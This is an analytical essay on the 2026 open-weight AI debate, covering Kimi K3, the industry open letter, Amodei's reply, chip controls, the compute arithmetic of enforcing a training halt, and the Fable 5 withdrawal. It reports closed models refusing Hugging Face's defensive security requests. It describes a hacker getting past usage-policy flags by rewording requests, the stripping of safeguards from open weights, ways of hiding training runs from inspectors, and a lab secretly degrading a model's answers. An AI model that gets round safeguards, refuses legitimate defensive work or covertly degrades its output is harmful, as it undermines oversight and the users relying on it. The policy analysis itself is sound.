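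Openness became an urgent political question in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. US officials considered banning Chinese open models. According to Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in his first post on X on 24 July, a week after the release. The letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

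The version from Nvidia had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI first stayed out but joined over the weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), though Anthropic notably had not.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that customers keep control of their data and can leave a supplier they dislike, and that competition spreads to chips, cloud services and applications. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

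The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect or be compromised in a break-in, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The risks they concede are serious and are the main reason to test models before release, but the signatories, who want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", propose no compulsory test.

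Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. Zuckerberg's analogy of superintelligent lawyers fits this case poorly, because two lawyers in court have the same kind of task and the same amount of time. Software defenders can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured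 and given to several billion people.

LeCun answered in 2024 that studies increasingly showed language models to be no more help with a biological weapon than a search engine and a library. Building one also takes laboratory skill that no text can supply. He compared it to a rocket engine, which even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions will blow up a dozen times before one works. This was a reasonable view of the models of that time, but it may not hold for much stronger ones, so somebody has to repeat the studies for each generation. Amodei wants to require such studies for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but exempt weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

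Zuckerberg prefers to wait, noting that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. If harmful examples emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". That might work with a closed model, but a company that releases an open one can change only its next release, not the one that did the harm. His argument about defence also relies on more than giving everyone the same model at the same time. He expects defenders to have more compute and sometimes more advanced models, and he wants labs to give the government early versions of new models during training so that it can secure critical systems first.

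In practice Meta does test its models. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met the thresholds in Meta's own framework for severe risks. Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. He and Amodei differ mainly on who has the final say, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls the company these directors serve.

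### Hugging Face's defence

The best evidence for the signatories' claim about defenders came from the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself after closed models refused to help, presumably because of their safeguards against assisting hackers. A request to analyse an attack can look very much like a request to carry one out. Zuckerberg cites the incident in support of open models, and he has a point, because a victim in the middle of a break-in has no time to convince a supplier that its intentions are good.

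But one case shows only that an open model can be useful to a defender when closed ones fail. It doesn't show how many attackers the same models help, since attackers have no reason to report it. Closed labs could also fix part of the problem by giving pre-approved security teams versions that refuse less. And Hugging Face used an existing model, which it could still have used if labs had stopped training stronger ones. The case is therefore a weak argument against a pause, though it is a good one against banning Chinese open models.

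### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun and Ng have long suspected that the warnings serve a commercial purpose. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain. Ng said that month that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open source. He made the case again in a 2026 interview summarised in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). A company that has spent billions on a model finds it inconvenient when somebody releases a comparable one free. Costly regulation would then protect established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply.

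American AI companies have an incentive to support a ban on Chinese open models. Amodei himself wrote that such a ban would protect them from competition, but he insisted that this had "never been my goal" and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. White House AI adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

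The other side has plenty to gain too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, was openly sceptical of everyone involved. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds its services on other companies' models, and its president said it wants cheaper ones. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Ng runs several AI ventures. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would rule out most of those on both sides.

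The charge fits the 2023 pause especially badly. The letter would have restrained OpenAI first, and OpenAI did not ask for it. Bengio had no closed model to protect, and Mostaque's company depended on publishing weights. Government intervention has not reliably favoured the companies that issue warnings, either. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns. Two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun accused in 2023 have now signed a letter defending open weights, after some delay.

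Ng's concern about tolls is harder to dismiss when testing is compulsory. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so a strict tester might reasonably examine an open model with the safeguards removed. A very capable model could then fail if it were open but pass if it were closed, and the test would effectively ban the strongest open models, even if nobody had called for a ban. Amodei says the test results should decide, and mentions research on new training methods that may make open models safer. If the danger is real, an effective ban would be justified, but it would also suit Anthropic very well, which is a good reason to keep companies that sell closed models from writing the test.

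## Whether a halt can be enforced once weights are public

In 2023, Ng made the practical objection that competing labs and countries would not agree to slow down if asked. He accepted that a government might still be able to force them, though he disliked the idea.

Open-source developers go further and argue that controlling access to models fails. An early version of this argument came from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches deep learning and publishes free software for it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) opposed plans to license the most capable models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, so preventing misuse would require limiting people to a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But anyone who badly wanted full access, he argued, could train a model from scratch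 or obtain one by bribery, blackmail or theft. He concluded that the most powerful technology would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous.

Howard's worry, like others about concentrated power, applies more to licences than to a halt. If everyone obeys a halt, nobody has the stronger model, so the imbalance he feared arises only if somebody cheats.

By June 2026 the argument had moved from stolen weights to weights anyone can download. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He described a not very skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two closed models flagged ten violations of their usage policies, and each time the hacker reworded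 the request and carried on. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own machine. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on export bans and more on fixing insecure systems.

Howard and Uren mostly discuss who can get access to a model that already exists, whereas the 2023 letter called for a stop to training stronger ones. Whether public weights defeat a halt depends on whether the halt is meant to stop people from running a released model, modifying it, or training its successor.

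### Running, modifying and training

Running a model takes the least hardware. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The largest open models need more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights, which take up 1.5 terabytes at half a byte each, so it needs a server or two full of AI chips. Many companies and universities have such servers, and outsiders can't tell which models those servers run.

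A government can order websites to delete their copies and forbid companies to use the model. It can't reach the copies people already have, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter conceded. Amodei argued in the reply Anthropic published that a ban on American businesses using these models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

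How much this matters depends on what the released models can do. Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws, had leaked in April. He expected more break-ins but no sudden leap in risk. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. His argument is about living with open models and doesn't depend on whether anyone could stop the next one.

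Modifying a model, for example to remove its safeguards, can cost little more than running it. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors point out in a paper on unsolved technical problems in open-weight safety that people can then use the modified models without oversight. Police might find a particular offender afterwards, but no regulator could expect to monitor everyone who has a few graphics cards.

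Some modification is much more ambitious. After a model has learned from an enormous body of text, its developer improves it through further training, called post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and wrote that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, with every gain coming from post-training. In a controlled test, Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Moonshot improved Kimi K3 in a similar way, spending substantially more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) also describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it.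 Someone with suitable data could presumably restore some of that ability with further training.

Public weights weaken a halt most by letting anyone build on the expensive base models that the developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro paid for. A rule that counts only the compute used in a model's initial training would miss both models. A rule against anything "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold in the 2023 letter, would cover them, but inspectors would have nothing to measure until training was over.

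Training a new frontier model from scratch is much harder to hide, because it requires thousands of chips, which downloading a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't provide. An Nvidia H100, the usual AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 of them for three months. The chipmaker and the electricity company would notice. Of all the AI computing power shipped since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The US and Chinese governments could therefore stop most of the world's large training runs if both wanted to.

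### How soon followers would catch up

The harder case is a halt that only American companies obey. Open models give the best public evidence of how far behind those companies' rivals are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No stronger open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

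Other tests show longer gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity tests. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December but as good at cyber tasks as one from February. So open models may not lag unusually far behind in cybersecurity.

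These estimates may all understate the gap. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

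Suppose the followers are *L* months behind when the leaders stop, and then advance at a fraction *s* of their previous speed. They would catch up after *L*/*s* months. With a three-month lag and no loss of speed, Moonshot would catch up three months into a six-month halt and lead for the remaining three. With a seven-month lag, it would not catch up before the halt ended. At half speed, it would need the full six months to close even a three-month lag.

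Ng's objection is strongest if *s* is close to 1, but there are good reasons to think *s* is lower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a lab with a tenth of a leader's compute might keep up. The lab can discover better methods itself, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Only discovering better methods lets it overtake the leader, and Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute discover them faster, since testing ideas also takes a lot of compute. Distillation probably lets a follower manage with several times less compute, but not ten times less, and it needs a stronger model to learn from. If the leaders stopped training but kept selling access to their existing models, followers could use distillation to approach the level of those models, but would need other methods to surpass it.

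The autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether Chinese labs depended on copying American models. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese labs released only small, fast models. Many people concluded that the labs had depended on copying. Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) treats it as the most direct counterexample. Moonshot had earlier attributed K3's gains to its own architecture, including a new optimiser and a new form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate words to one another.

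佘 is right that distillation can't explain everything. But two months is a short time, and Moonshot could have trained on outputs collected before the defences were in place. The episode is also poor evidence about a halt, because the American companies kept releasing stronger models throughout, and competitors learn from each release what is possible. On this evidence, followers would slow down but not stop, and within about a year they would probably overtake American companies that had halted. That is quick enough to make a long halt by one country unattractive, though in a six-month halt the country might lose little more than its lead.

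None of this depends much on open weights. Amazon has to obey American law whether or not it publishes Ergo, and Moonshot could overtake halted American labs just as easily with a model it kept secret. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) notes that Chinese labs already seem to be keeping more of their best models closed. The obstacle to a halt is that a rival country may refuse to stop, as Ng said in 2023.

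### How a compute limit erodes

Even if every country agreed, a fixed limit on compute would get weaker, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If efficiency improves *r*-fold each year, a capability that takes *C*0 operations today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*0 / *r*^*t*

operations after *t* years. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes *r* about 2.8. With *r* = 3, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need 10^25 after about 2.1 years and 10^24 after 4.2. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example become 3,000 and then 300. A hidden run of 300 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

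The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold saving in computation could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. A halt could lengthen that time by reducing the large experiments in which labs test new methods, while AI that does research could shorten it. A developer following others, who already knows that something can be done, may also save much more than average. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of its admittedly speculative figure for OpenAI's earlier model o1.

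At *r* = 3, the requirement falls by a factor of only 1.7 over six months, so erosion is a weak objection to the pause people asked for in 2023 but a serious one to a halt meant to last until alignment is solved. A treaty enforcing such a halt would have to lower its limit regularly, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips while the world's stock kept growing. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

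### Chip controls and inspections

The main reply to Ng is that a country without enough chips can't overtake anyone, whether or not it agrees to pause. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, prevent smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The paper argues that closing the remaining loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

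Anthropic wants that lead in order to stay ahead, and it would profit from weaker competition. But a lead that long would also let the United States pause for six months, or perhaps a year, without falling behind. Ng's objection to a short halt would then be much weaker.

People still get around the controls, however, and Anthropic's own paper describes how. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. That gap looks fixable, since data centres don't move and their owners know who the customers are. Smuggling is harder to stop, but supplying a frontier training run would require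 smuggling a great many chips.

A halt that included China would also need inspections. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check the snapshots against those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large number of chips in secret.

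Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, drafted a treaty along similar lines in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. The post-training limit would help with open weights because it covers someone who downloads a base model and tries to make it much stronger. But at the rate used above, only about 30 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in three months. The treaty would therefore have inspectors monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and it would forbid some research that improves training methods. These measures would be far more intrusive than anything the 2023 signatories requested, and they wouldn't recover models that people had already downloaded.

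Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that their DiLoCo method let separate groups of chips train a small language model together while exchanging 500 times less data than usual. Spreading out a run makes it harder to find by looking for a giant building, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so tracking every chip from the factory remains the better defence.

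A halt would be hardest to enforce against a secret state project. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. Satellites can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are computing, and a government can turn inspectors away. Chip controls would limit the size of such a project but not prevent it. They might also make a treaty harder to reach, since Beijing has little reason to accept a halt that freezes an American lead.

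Amodei sees room for a narrower agreement. He accepts that the compulsory safety tests he wants would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. Such tests wouldn't require the US or China to stop training.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could stop a closed model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching Fable off for all users for about three weeks.

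The order restricted use but not training, and Anthropic was selling a stronger model, Fable 5.1, by the start of September. A government that can make a company withdraw a product within days could presumably also order it to stop a training run, but nobody has tested that power, and a company might challenge it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment. Ball wants to find cases that would persuade a court to treat creating, distributing and using frontier AI as protected expression. If he succeeded, the government would find it harder to halt even a closed model.

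Ng opposed the order and wrote in The Batch that governments, including American allies, had seen how suddenly the United States could cut off their access and would now invest in alternatives such as open source. He thought American chip restrictions had similarly sped up China's slow-moving chip industry, and that Chinese threats over rare earths had sped up the development of American supply. He also blamed Anthropic, which had restricted the use of Fable 5 to build competing language models and had at first secretly made the model's answers worse for people doing such research.

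Ng's prediction about incentives is plausible. A hospital in Paris or a ministry in Seoul would be foolish to depend entirely on a service that the US government can switch off at short notice. Ng himself said it remained to be seen whether the new investment would produce frontier models. The comparison with chips isn't encouraging for him. Anthropic points out in its paper that China launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and Huawei's share of production suggests that effort alone hasn't closed the gap. It is also too early to judge, since any lab that released a strong open model in 2026 had probably planned it before June.

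In 2023, Ng cited the government's power to shut down servers as a reason not to fear AI. In 2026, he saw the use of that power as a reason to want models that no government can shut down. He can consistently think that the power is useful in an emergency and that Washington misused it in this case. But his earlier reassurance weakens as open alternatives succeed, because governments can't shut them down.

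Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's general index, and Ergo matched it on 1 December. The index doesn't measure hacking specifically, and Moonshot had reduced Kimi's hacking ability. Still, less than five months after Anthropic released Fable 5, people could download a more capable model overall, which no Commerce Department order can switch off.
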